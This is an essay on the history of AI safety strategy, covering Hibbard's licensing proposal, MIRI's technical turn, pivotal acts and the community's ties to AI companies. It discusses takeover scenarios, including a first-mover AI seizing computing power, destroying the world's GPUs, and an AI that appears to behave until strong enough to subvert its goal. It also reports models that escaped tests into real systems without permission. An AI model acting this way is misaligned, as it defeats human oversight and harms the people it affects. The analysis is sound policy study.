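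Hibbard offered two ways to enforce the rule. Under the stricter one, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build such machines. Under the other, private projects could get licences, but government inspectors would work inside their design teams, and the designers would have to convince them that the AI was safe. Powerful chips would detect when they were part of a large cluster and stop working without an inspection certificate. The government could also ban open sales of the fastest chips. He expected the police to find illegal projects through informers, since projects that large would employ many people, who would quarrel. Treaties would ban military use of machines above the same limit, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would coordinate inspections.

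Parts of this proposal resemble much later policy. Biden's 2023 order also set thresholds based on computing power, although it required reports rather than licences, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The order covered computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, which is 100,000 times Hibbard's limit of 10¹⁵. Its best-known threshold, 10²⁶ operations, can't be compared directly with Hibbard's because it was a total for training one model rather than a speed.

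A fixed limit on computing power can quickly go out of date. Hibbard thought that chips would stop improving at around 10¹² operations per second. A single Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ at the low precision common in AI work, so one chip reaches the limit he set for a whole machine. But Hibbard also saw in 2003 that chip factories are much less widespread than chips, which is still the main reason to think that governments could control large AI projects. Yudkowsky's own later call for a worldwide halt, in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, relies on limiting and tracking chips.

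Yudkowsky attacked the happiness requirement in a message that Hibbard quoted in his reply of 30 May. Yudkowsky pointed out that a drug could make people look happy, and that an AI could satisfy the rule even better by replacing humanity with vast numbers of tiny smiling mannequins. He added that the AI would appear to work until it was strong enough to do this. Hibbard began his answer with the premise that an intelligent system uses a model of the world to predict long-term effects.

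They had much the same argument in 2006, when Yudkowsky used Hibbard's work as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), Hibbard accused him of confusing reinforcement learning, a general framework in which an AI learns to obtain rewards, with one particular algorithm. According to Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories*, Hibbard also insisted that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would never mistake a tiny picture of a smile for a real one. Yudkowsky had the stronger argument, because an AI that can tell the two apart will not necessarily prefer the real one.

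This was only a partial victory. Hibbard had proposed a specific regulation with a plausible means of enforcement, and the mannequins counted against the goal he wanted to make compulsory, but not against licences, inspections or chip controls. His draft would also have written one man's untested theory into law, which Yudkowsky had warned about in 2001. Without the happiness requirement, inspectors would still have had no reliable test of a safe design, but they could have tracked who was building what and perhaps slowed them down. Yudkowsky did not want to slow AI down at the time, so he would not have seen that as a benefit.

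The exchange also contains Yudkowsky's most hostile remarks about democratic government. On 29 May he wrote that democracy had "known bugs" and that Congress could not understand how little it knew. He thought that people who felt entitled to power by the voters' support would lack the humility to survive the Singularity. Hibbard saw contempt for ordinary people in this and compared MIRI's supporters to the Marxists he had argued with in the 1960s and 1970s. Both men were writing quickly in the middle of a quarrel, but Yudkowsky had added to his argument of 2001, that Congress would choose bad rules for a hard technical problem, by also treating the confidence people drew from voters' support as a danger.

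Three years later, shortly before a conference at Stanford, Hibbard sent in a question for him. Hibbard asked whether MIRI intended to build AI before anyone else and take over the world before governments could react and, if not, who except a government could make other people use MIRI's design.

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky thought it likely that a Friendly AI would become a "Sysop", a kind of operating system for the Solar System that would leave people free but prevent them from attacking each other or creating minds to torture. He stressed that the AI would have to decide whether this was a good idea, rather than its programmers deciding in advance. His position doesn't seem to come from a simple dislike of central power. He thought the world probably needed an enforcer that nobody could escape, but he did not trust human institutions with that role.

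### Local, majoritarian and unanimous strategies

Yudkowsky gave a more systematic account of his strategy in his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), and was less dismissive of politics than before. He wrote that a majoritarian strategy, such as passing a national law, could sometimes work for people who had decades to build a movement and defeat its opponents. But it took luck as well as effort, and the movements found in history books were the few that had succeeded. He warned that nobody should try it without being ready to spend a lifetime on it, and that one lifetime would not be enough.

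Yudkowsky thought local strategies, which a small group can carry out, were usually more plausible. He considered it "vastly easier" to raise $100 million than to bring about a global political change. This comparison is unfair to politics because raising the money is only the first step towards a Friendly AI, whereas a global political change is a finished result, and one of the hardest to achieve. A fairer comparison would be between the chance of building a Friendly AI with $100 million and the chance of passing a useful national law with the same money.

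Which type of strategy could work depended on what AIs would be able to do. Yudkowsky described four possible situations:

| What AIs can do | Strategy |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from a few unFriendly ones | Majoritarian: make most AIs Friendly |
| The first AI cannot cause a catastrophe alone, and one Friendly AI with the help of human institutions can hold off any number of unFriendly ones | Local and easy: build one Friendly AI |
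| The first AI to pass some threshold can wipe out humanity if it is unFriendly, or stop hostile AIs if it is Friendly | Local and extremely hard: make the first one Friendly |
| One unFriendly AI can destroy humanity despite the Friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Unanimous, and therefore hopeless |

He suggested two laws for the majoritarian case. One would make researchers report publicly how they planned to keep their AIs Friendly, and the other would penalise researchers whose AIs caused damage. Neither would prevent every mistake, but together they might ensure that most AIs were Friendly. In 2001 he had expected any AI regulation that Congress adopted to be unworkable. He now thought these two laws would be useful, but inadequate because of how AI was likely to behave.

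Yudkowsky considered the third situation, which he called the first-mover effect, the most likely. In it, everything depends on whichever AI first passes some threshold, such as self-improvement. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads, on average, to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out after about 1,700 improvements. If each leads to 1.0006, the process can continue without limit. A tiny difference in ability could therefore separate an ordinary AI from one that no rival can catch up with. An AI might also win by seizing the internet's computing power, or by developing nanotechnology a few hours before its rival.

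A simple example shows how much the difference between these situations matters. Suppose that 100 projects each have a 1% chance of producing an AI that would destroy humanity if it could. On average, one of them will produce such an AI. If the Friendly AIs can contain it, that failure rate is tolerable. If the first powerful AI determines the outcome, the risk is about 1%, provided the winning project is as careful as the others. If every failure is fatal and nobody can stop new projects, humanity survives only if all 100 succeed. The chance of that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, if the projects fail independently.

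Yudkowsky argued that a majoritarian strategy only works if a single defector cannot cause a global catastrophe. That condition seems too strict. In the same example, if a law stopped 90 of the 100 projects and the other ten carried on illegally, the chance of survival would rise from 37% to about 90%. He would presumably reply that the danger returns with each new project, just as someone who keeps dealing cards will eventually turn up the ace of clubs. After five rounds of ten illegal projects, the chance of survival would fall to about 60%. The law could therefore give people time to find a permanent solution, but it would not be one itself. Yudkowsky had denied in 2001 that waiting would help, because cheaper computing would make AI easier to build and leave Friendliness as hard as before. That argument is weaker if researchers use the extra time to study Friendliness.

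The first-mover problem can arise without a very fast takeoff. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2008) called some of the chapter's claims about speed implausible, but pointed out that the argument only requires the first AI to have an important advantage. An AI could gain one over several years if its owners stayed ahead. Someone could therefore expect slow progress and still care mainly about who finishes first, so views on takeoff speed are an imperfect guide to who should have favoured regulation.

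Yudkowsky admitted he might be wrong about sudden jumps, but thought it safer to prepare for them. An AI that stays Friendly in extreme conditions should stay Friendly in milder ones, just as a bridge built for trucks can also carry cars. If no jump came, people could switch to making most AIs Friendly. This is reasonable advice for technical research, because most of the work would still be useful, but it is much less convincing for politics. He had written a few pages earlier that majoritarian strategies take decades, so people who waited to see whether AI would grow slowly would begin their political work very late.

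## Why did MIRI and its allies choose technical research?

In 2008 Yudkowsky thought a small group building a Friendly AI was more likely to succeed than a political movement, but MIRI did fairly little technical research for the next four years. It ran an annual conference, taught people to reason better and built up the community around LessWrong. It named Friendly AI as its main approach in 2010, and in early 2013 it decided to work on little besides Friendly AI.

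### The 2010 paper

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) spent only a few sentences on regulation. They noted that Bill Joy and others wanted global restrictions, but argued that the enormous benefits a well-designed AI could bring, such as eradicating diseases, and the competitive advantages of AI "would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce". They wrote that MIRI's "primary approach" had therefore been to promote Friendly AI.

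This argument is weaker than it looks because it applies only to the most demanding kind of regulation, a worldwide restriction, and not to the reporting and liability laws that Yudkowsky had suggested two years earlier. But it does not depend on distrust of the state. In 2001 Yudkowsky had expected Congress to write unworkable rules, whereas the 2010 objection was that countries and companies would have strong reasons to cheat.

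The paper's argument also relied on a fast takeoff. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought the first AI with humanlike research ability might become superintelligent "more rapidly than researchers and policy-makers can develop adequate safety measures". They suspected that powerful AI would come from new software insights, and inspectors would find a project like that harder to notice than one that needed huge amounts of hardware.

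Their list of research worth starting also covered institutions: better ways for society to respond to scientific evidence, methods of international cooperation, and ways to avoid an arms race that the least careful competitor might win. But they listed these only as topics to study, and they admitted that MIRI was too small to do all the research itself.

### The survey of proposals

The fullest comparison of the alternatives came from Kaj Sotala of MIRI and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. MIRI released their survey in 2013, and a journal published a revised version in 2015. Sotala and Yampolskiy gave their own verdict on each kind of proposal for society:

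| Proposal | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Rejected | It makes sense only if AI is very remote or harmless, early work is useless, or human extinction does not matter |
| Integrate AIs into society | Not enough alone | Enforcing the rules against powerful AIs would itself require safe AIs |
| Regulate research | Generally supported | An arms race would be one of the worst outcomes, and countries have regulated many other technologies |
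| Enhance human abilities | Possibly useful | Copying human minds into computers might buy time, but AIs would probably overtake them |
| Relinquish AI | Rejected | People have never permanently given up such a general-purpose technology |

The main proposal for integrating AIs into society came from Robin Hanson, who cared less about AIs' values than about whether they obeyed the law. If AIs respected property rights, humans could live off their wealth much as retired people do. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubted that this would last. They cited Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because engines had made their work worth less than their feed. They also worried that AIs might trick people into a series of legal but ruinous trades. Hanson's plan required a slow takeoff, while a safe design might work at any speed, so they preferred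 to concentrate on design.

Hanson's position is useful evidence that views on takeoff speed shaped MIRI's strategy, because he rejected the hard takeoff and looked to legal institutions for protection. However, he relied on property and contract, the parts of the law that libertarians like best, so his answer also fits his politics.

Sotala and Yampolskiy listed many obstacles to regulation. Every country would have to cooperate, and AI would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme. Nobody had found a clear line between ordinary and dangerous AI. Developers who resented the rules might obey the letter but not the spirit of them, and interest groups would lobby over them. Most academics did not take the danger seriously, which made regulation unlikely in the near future. A sudden breakthrough might persuade politicians, but negotiating a treaty could then take longer than finishing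 the AI.

Most of these obstacles concern AI or the politics of the time, and only the point about lobbying is a general complaint about government. The survey also covered some fairly detailed proposals, including one writer's call for a treaty under which a body of experts would decide when a technology had become worrying enough that governments would have to regulate the research or temporarily ban it.

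Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdict in favour of regulation shows that a MIRI researcher could support it in principle while his employer did nothing to bring it about. They still considered research into safe AI "the primary solution". For the long run, they had most hope for AIs that learn human values. They also wanted mathematical proofs that an AI would keep its goals when it changed its own code, but admitted that such proofs might be impossible.

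### The 2013 decision

MIRI decided on its new strategy between January and March 2013, with input from more than 20 outside advisers. MIRI (2013) announced that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of Friendly AI. It left outreach largely to FHI at Oxford and a new centre at Cambridge, whose universities had more prestige than MIRI.

In the announcement, MIRI also explained why it preferred mathematics to strategy research, the study of how AI will develop and what might reduce the risk. Few people knew enough to do good strategy research, and newcomers struggled to catch up because much of the earlier thinking had never been written down clearly. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone on the technical theory, so MIRI had an advantage there. Mathematicians could also work on a clear problem without sharing MIRI's fears. Timothy Gowers,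 a Fields Medalist, had commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog. A small workshop also cost only about $5,000.

According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the change produced about as much public research on Friendly AI in one year as in all previous years combined. Strategy research continued on a smaller scale. MIRI's *2013 in Review: Strategic and Expository Research* (2014) lists "Racing to the Precipice", a paper on AI races, and a paper by Bostrom and MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, on why the world needs Friendly AI.

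None of the reasons in the announcement involves government. MIRI was choosing between kinds of research and outreach, and does not seem to have considered lobbying. Perhaps its leaders distrusted politics too much to do so, but an institute of researchers might easily have overlooked lobbying anyway.

### Would the world's elites cope?

Muehlhauser soon took up the question of government. In a 2013 LessWrong post, *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, he asked whether elites could handle the creation of AI without the special efforts that Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought necessary. By "elites" he meant corporate leaders as well as politicians.

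Muehlhauser set out a hopeful argument and credited its basic structure to the MIRI researcher Carl Shulman. The argument was that AI will probably give visible warnings before it becomes dangerous, that elites will respond to them as they did to the risk of asteroids, and that their precautions will be good enough. Muehlhauser doubted every step. He saw a more than 10% chance that there would be no visible warning, thought elites often failed to act even with plenty of warning, and expected their precautions to fall short. His examples of elite failure were the 2008 financial crisis, climate change and the Iraq War.

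In a follow-up that June, *Elites and AI*, he answered "probably not" and collected other people's opinions. The cryptographer Wei Dai expected elites to make a last-minute attempt to slow AI down, probably too late. The economist James Miller feared a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, even though both would be safer going slowly. Paul Christiano, a young AI safety researcher, was more hopeful. He expected the danger to become clear years in advance and researchers to practise on slightly easier problems before they faced the hardest ones. Anna Salamon of MIRI pointed out that nobody would profit from an AI that killed everyone, so people had a strong reason to cooperate.

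Muehlhauser warned that his sample was not representative, but it shows that people close to MIRI disagreed about elites. His own pessimism was also a poor reason to avoid politics, because help might have been especially valuable if politicians were likely to fail without it. One reader suggested putting a dull government department full of people with technical PhDs in charge of AI, and wondered how hard it would be for a few LessWrong users to get jobs in one that already existed.

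### The October conversation

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed MIRI's strategy with three sceptics: Holden Karnofsky, who co-led the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist there. MIRI (2014) published a summary of their disagreements and a 62-page edited transcript. The conversation contains evidence for most of the five possible causes of the community's strategy.

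The most common reasons concern skills and contacts. Muehlhauser said he had moved from strategy to technical research partly because nobody else would make the technical progress, but he gave more weight to other reasons. In MIRI's transcript, he says that technical work attracted very intelligent people more easily and got more attention from academics. He hoped to interest the same people in strategy, and was starting a reading group on a draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for some people who had attended the mathematics workshops. He also thought that some strategic questions could be answered only by trying to design a Friendly AI. Other groups had meanwhile taken over much of MIRI's earlier work.

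The need to recruit even influenced which mathematics MIRI did. One of its best-known problems was the "Löbian obstacle", which arises when an AI tries to prove that a modified version of itself will reason reliably. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a consistent formal system of the usual kind cannot prove that everything it proves is true, so the AI cannot fully trust a successor that uses the same system. Yudkowsky said this might not be an important obstacle to building AI, but its great merit was that it was "crisp" enough for other people to work on.

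He also came close to saying that he would have trusted institutions more if he had expected a slower takeoff. He said he would have been "much more optimistic of our civilization handling it well" if he had expected a series of AI disasters, each somewhat worse than the last. He expected a sudden jump instead, so the worst problems would appear only when it was too late to learn from them.

Distrust of government came up when Karnofsky argued that Friendly AI was far too hard for Yudkowsky's small team. Karnofsky pointed out that people had sometimes agreed not to use a dangerous technology until they were ready, often with the government taking control of it. Yudkowsky recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard had got Einstein to warn President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, but doubted that a president would act on such a letter now. Amodei replied that the biologist George Church had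 recently persuaded President Obama to spend $100 million on research. Amodei also believed that the US military's research agency had once declined to fund some synthetic biology because of the danger.

Yudkowsky then ranked risks from easiest to hardest to understand: asteroids, climate change, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and AI. He thought the government could grasp that biotechnology was dangerous, though not how dangerous, but that "AI is just beyond them". He was pessimistic about politicians in general, but much more so about their grasp of AI than of other technologies, so his view did not come simply from disliking the state. He probably underestimated politicians, since a president issued an order on AI safety ten years later, although recognising a danger is much easier than dealing with it.

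Karnofsky and Amodei thought it was relatively easy to get people to rally behind a safety issue, while Yudkowsky thought it was hard. Yet even Karnofsky, who had a much higher opinion of government than Yudkowsky did, did not propose lobbying in 2013. He wanted MIRI to persuade machine learning researchers like Steinhardt's colleagues that the danger was real, so that they would be careful and help solve the problem. This is some of the best evidence that distrust of government was not decisive in the choice of technical research, though Karnofsky was advising MIRI on its existing work and might have answered differently if asked how to spend a large budget.

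The two sides disagreed about whether a political opening existed, so the lack of one was partly a matter of opinion. Nobody suggested that donors had chosen the strategy, but this is weak evidence that they hadn't, because an organisation is unlikely to say publicly that it does what its donors like. MIRI did write in its strategy for 2013 that money somewhat limited its hiring, which would have made cheap workshops attractive whatever its donors thought.

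Another reason for caution, which does not fit neatly under any of the five causes, was that politicians who noticed AI might try to build it faster. Yudkowsky thought prominent AI researchers could perhaps get funding for a $100 million project by telling the government it needed AI to fight terrorists, but was less sure that anyone could explain Friendly AI to politicians. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, a LessWrong post that favoured cooperation, warned that too much open talk of an arms race might speed one up. Someone with this fear could think governments were highly competent and still prefer not to alert them.

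### Differential technological development

The general principle behind MIRI's choice was differential technological development, which Bostrom introduced in 2002. He proposed that people should try to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. For AI, this means trying to make safety research advance faster than research that makes AI more capable. Whether safety research comes first matters more than when AI arrives, because a delay from 2030 to 2050 makes AI no safer if nobody uses the extra 20 years for that research.

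A simple model shows why the principle favoured technical research. Suppose safety requires S person-years of work and building a dangerous AI requires C, with s people working on safety and c people building AI. Safety will be ready first if S/s is less than C/c, so doubling the number of safety researchers helps as much as halving the number of people building AI. If there are ten safety researchers and 10,000 AI developers, doubling the researchers requires ten recruits, while halving the developers requires 5,000 people to stop work.

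This calculation leaves out some important things. One law can slow thousands of developers, so a campaigner does not have to persuade them one by one. Safety research may also help people build AI sooner. And Karnofsky thought many of the hardest safety problems should wait until researchers had better AI tools. If so, early recruits would achieve less than the calculation implies. Sotala and Yampolskiy wrote that it is often unclear what to speed up. Building AI early, while computers are slow, might make its progress more gradual, but it would leave less time to work out which designs are safe.

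Bostrom's principle calls for both slowing AI down and speeding up safety work. MIRI chose the safety work, mainly because it seemed achievable for a small group. In the October conversation, Muehlhauser said that many safer approaches would become possible if the whole world could be convinced to stop building AI. He evidently saw the advantage of a halt but did not expect one.

*Superintelligence* gave governments a larger role than MIRI's plans did. Bostrom thought that a government would probably try to nationalise any project on its territory that seemed close to a takeoff, and that a powerful state might use spying or force to obtain one abroad. If international institutions were strong enough by then, they might take control of the leading projects. He wanted AI projects to collaborate, because a race would tempt them to neglect safety. He also thought they should develop superintelligence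 only for the benefit of all humanity.

Still, Bostrom did not campaign for a particular law. He doubted that relinquishing a technology would last, because he expected continued research to produce every important technology eventually. For the near future he recommended strategic analysis, technical work on safety, and building a group of capable people who took the problem seriously. He took a fast takeoff seriously, and although he had no special hostility to the state, his immediate recommendations were close to MIRI's.

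### Pivotal acts

A safe design does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy pointed out that any solution must make nearly all AIs safe or prevent the unsafe ones from doing much harm. Someone who had given up on governments needed a way to do this without them, and Yudkowsky proposed a "pivotal act", in which one team builds an AI that is safe enough for a limited task and uses it to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one.

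The idea had several forerunners. In 2001, Yudkowsky had imagined a Friendly AI that would police the Solar System. Ben Goertzel had proposed an "AGI Nanny" that would watch the Earth through surveillance systems, control a large force of robots, and block dangerous technologies for a fixed period before handing over to a more intelligent AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this proposal had promise but doubted that the Nanny's goals would be much easier to specify than those of any other powerful AI. Karnofsky had suggested that the first team with an AI that only answered questions might become powerful enough to stop all the other teams.

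In April 2022, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had worked at MIRI, argued against plans for a company with a powerful AI to shut down other projects by force. He counted hacking, sabotage with tiny robots, manipulative media campaigns and threats as force. He thought an organisation with this aim would do harm long before it had a powerful AI. Its staff would find it hard to trust each other, since they would be preparing to impose their will on the world. Other developers would see it as a threat, share less with it and hurry to get ahead. He also argued that the company would not have to do the enforcing itself, because it could demonstrate the danger and help governments and other institutions to act.

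That June, Yudkowsky gave his side of the argument in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". He thought it would not be enough for the leading developer to hold back, because computer chips were everywhere and methods kept improving, so several others would be able to destroy the world a few years later. He also thought that any AI weak enough to be safe without much effort would be too weak to prevent this. His standard example of a pivotal act was to destroy all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. He said he would not choose that act and was using it to show roughly how much power an AI would need.

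Defenders can also reply that a pivotal act need not be hostile. A team might act with a government's consent, or use its AI to invent something that made dangerous projects easier to detect. Critch answered part of this in a second post by suggesting that many people and institutions could bring about the same result together. That would require more coordination but involve less extreme risks.

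Critch had the better argument about the effects of planning for a pivotal act. Rivals can react to the plan now, even if the AI that would carry it out is never built. Yudkowsky's reply was about whether milder measures would work, but even if they would not, a harsh plan could still make the race worse. The plan also requires one team to get so far ahead that nobody can resist it, which looks harder now that several companies have AIs of similar ability.

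By the time MIRI had turned to policy, Yudkowsky no longer wanted a careful team to try to build superintelligence first. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, on the website for their 2025 book, he and Nate Soares argue that AI researchers are "flying blind", so it makes no difference whether good or bad people build superintelligence. They also think that stopping everyone might not be very hard.

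## Why did the community work with AI companies instead of opposing them?

For most of the 2010s, much of the AI safety community believed it mattered a great deal who built superintelligence. Its members advised the founders of AI companies, invested in those companies, worked at them and eventually started one of their own. They expected somebody to build very powerful AI whatever they did, and they wanted the builders to be people who took the danger seriously.

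### From DeepMind to Anthropic

Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and was among the first AI researchers to worry about them. He and Hassabis both spoke at MIRI's annual conference in 2010, the year they started the company. Thiel and Tallinn, who also funded MIRI, became early investors. Hassabis has said he always imagined pausing as superintelligence came closer, so that the world's best scientists could study the systems in detail. That plan would work only if DeepMind was well ahead, or rivals could overtake it during the pause.

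In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new charity whose founders included Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, brought academics, company researchers and AI safety writers together in Puerto Rico. An open letter released with the conference called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and several thousand people eventually signed it. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. The letter did not call for regulation or for anyone to slow down. AI researchers who would have dismissed a warning about extinction could sign a call for better engineering, and this made safety research much more respectable. But the letter was so mild that companies could agree with it without changing their plans.

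In December 2015, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several AI researchers announced OpenAI as a non-profit. Musk feared that Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, would control the most powerful AI. OpenAI's founders were worried about AI, but by starting OpenAI they also gave DeepMind a competitor.

Open Philanthropy (2017) then recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It wanted to be close to an organisation that employed top researchers, was advancing the field, and was openly trying to build AI that could transform the world. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted that description. It argued that if such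 AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing the risks.

Open Philanthropy at first disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis on distributing AI widely, because some discoveries might be safer if they stayed secret. By 2017 it no longer knew of any clear disagreement, but expected some in future. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage research on alignment and on future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano both worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Nobody at Open Philanthropy seems to have been similarly close to a senator, so these ties fit the idea that the community's contacts shaped its strategy. They don't show that the reasons for the grant were insincere.

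The grant had critics at the time. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman argued that the money could not matter much to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have wanted an endorsement of its claim to be a safety project.

Karnofsky was probably right that Open Philanthropy's money mattered less than its relationship with OpenAI. OpenAI had other wealthy backers, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, after OpenAI had created a profit-making arm. It is hard to tell how much Karnofsky influenced OpenAI as a board member before he left the board in 2021. But events in November 2023 showed the limits of a board seat. The board, which by then included Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave,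 and he was back within a week.

Members of the community also took jobs at AI companies. OpenAI and DeepMind both had safety teams by 2017, when Christiano, Amodei, Legg and colleagues published a method for training an AI on people's judgements of its behaviour. 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist charity that gives career advice, encouraged suitable readers to consider safety work at the leading companies and advertised vacancies there.

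Anthropic took this approach furthest. Its founders left OpenAI because they wanted a more safety-conscious company, and most of its early money came from people in or close to the Rationalist and effective altruism movements. Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune Open Philanthropy was giving away, also invested. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist later convicted of fraud, led a second round of $580 million.

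### The "fossil fuel community"

In 2022 the Rationalist blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" that included both oil companies and environmentalists. Exxon and Shell would work on "fossil fuel capabilities" and Greenpeace on "fossil fuel safety". They would all go to the same parties, and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Alexander thought AI safety worked like this. DeepMind and OpenAI had two of the biggest safety teams, and people who feared AI kept founding and funding the companies they were worried about.

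Alexander did not want the community to stop working with AI companies, even though the comparison makes the arrangement look absurd. He argued that a campaign to shame the companies would do the most damage to those that responded to shaming. If DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, a company that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, might take the lead. The leading companies also paid for good safety research and let their safety teams use the newest models. Most future safety researchers would have to come from the wider AI field, where people were neutral or mildly friendly but might see a hostile movement the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. The companies might also agree to temporary safety measures or help to draft rules. Alexander discussed ways to slow AI down through governments too, but thought the case for turning against the companies was "pretty slim".

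One difference between oil and AI supports Alexander's argument. An environmentalist can invent a solar panel without an oil company's help, but someone who wants to make an AI safe has to work on AIs. Yet oil companies also have engineers who prevent spills, and nobody concludes from this that Greenpeace should avoid criticising Shell. Alexander had shown that the community should want safety teams inside AI companies, but not how everyone else should behave.

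### How well have the arguments held up?

Supporters of cooperation argued that someone would build powerful AI anyway, that it was better for careful developers to build it than careless ones, that safety research needed access to the strongest models, and that hostility would drive AI researchers away.

Later events support the belief that someone would build advanced AI. Meta and several Chinese companies, which have no roots in the AI safety community, have built strong models. But they did so partly in response to OpenAI's success, so we can't infer from them how fast AI would have advanced without OpenAI. The claim that someone would build it eventually is much easier to defend than the claim that someone would build it just as soon, and only the second would mean that founding a new company did not speed up AI development.

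*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, conducted for the research organisation FAR AI between March 2023 and February 2024. Five thought the existence of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic was probably bad, because the companies had arguably brought powerful AI closer and fuelled a race. The researcher Daniel Filan, in a comparison much like Alexander's, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Another interviewee, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done more good than harm, since ChatGPT had given the public experience of AI and made policymakers pay attention. The sample was not representative and included nobody from MIRI, which would probably have supplied more critics.

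It is hard to dispute that careful builders are preferable if everything else stays the same, but a new competitor changes other things. Suppose a careless company has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it finishes first, and a careful company has a 10% chance. If the careful company enters the race and has an even chance of winning, the total risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if its entry makes both companies hurry, adding five percentage points to each one's risk, the total returns to 20%. In this invented example, a company can be much more careful than its rival and still not reduce the danger by competing.

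Amodei (2026) defends the premise in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the risk of AI depends on how carefully developers train and test a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing to hold it back. This is surely true, but careful developers have also had serious accidents. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed, within about a week of each other, that their models had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems without permission.

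It is also difficult to know in advance which companies will be careful. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because people might use it for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic, which had just said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public. A donor who had chosen one company as the safe one in 2021 would have had trouble reconciling that choice with these decisions.

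When a careful company refuses to do something, another may do it instead. Earlier in 2026, the US Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over safety limits. Hours later, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, while saying it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. This supports the belief that someone else will step in, but it also limits what one company can achieve by refusing.

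Of the arguments for working with AI companies, the one about access to their models has held up best. MIRI's researchers did mostly theoretical work, and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger told McLean that this made sense when there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. He thought that experiments had since become much more useful because the models had become much smarter. The largest companies own the most capable models, so their employees can study things that nobody else can.

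However, access to the companies also has drawbacks. Three of McLean's interviewees thought the community was too close to them. Researchers may come to want their employer to win, and some have signed agreements that restrict what they can say after leaving. In a 2024 essay, William Saunders, who worked on OpenAI's safety teams for three years, wrote that the company had threatened to take away departing employees' shares, worth millions of dollars, if they criticised it. OpenAI withdrew the threat only after it became public. Companies can also close their safety teams. In 2024, OpenAI broke up the team Saunders had worked on, and Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that it later dismantled another, which was meant to ensure that advanced AI benefited everyone.

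Researchers can also get access without joining a company. In November 2026 OpenAI announced pilot assessments in which four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work on site and examine its models, safeguards and monitoring. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI can still end the arrangement when it likes. Safety research needs access to the companies, but a law could require them to provide it instead of leaving it to their goodwill.

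There is less evidence about whether hostility would drive researchers away, because the community did not try it on any scale before 2023. Some of the harshest criticism has since come from inside the companies. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic, said in September 2026 that it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Fortune (2026) quotes another researcher's view that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". People who hold such views are unlikely to abandon safety research because an outsider criticised their employer. A campaign that treated every AI researcher as a villain might well do harm. Criticism of particular decisions is different, but people often applied the premise to that too.

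### Voluntary safety frameworks

The most important product of this cooperation was the voluntary safety framework, in which a company promises to add safeguards when a model reaches a stated level of capability. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

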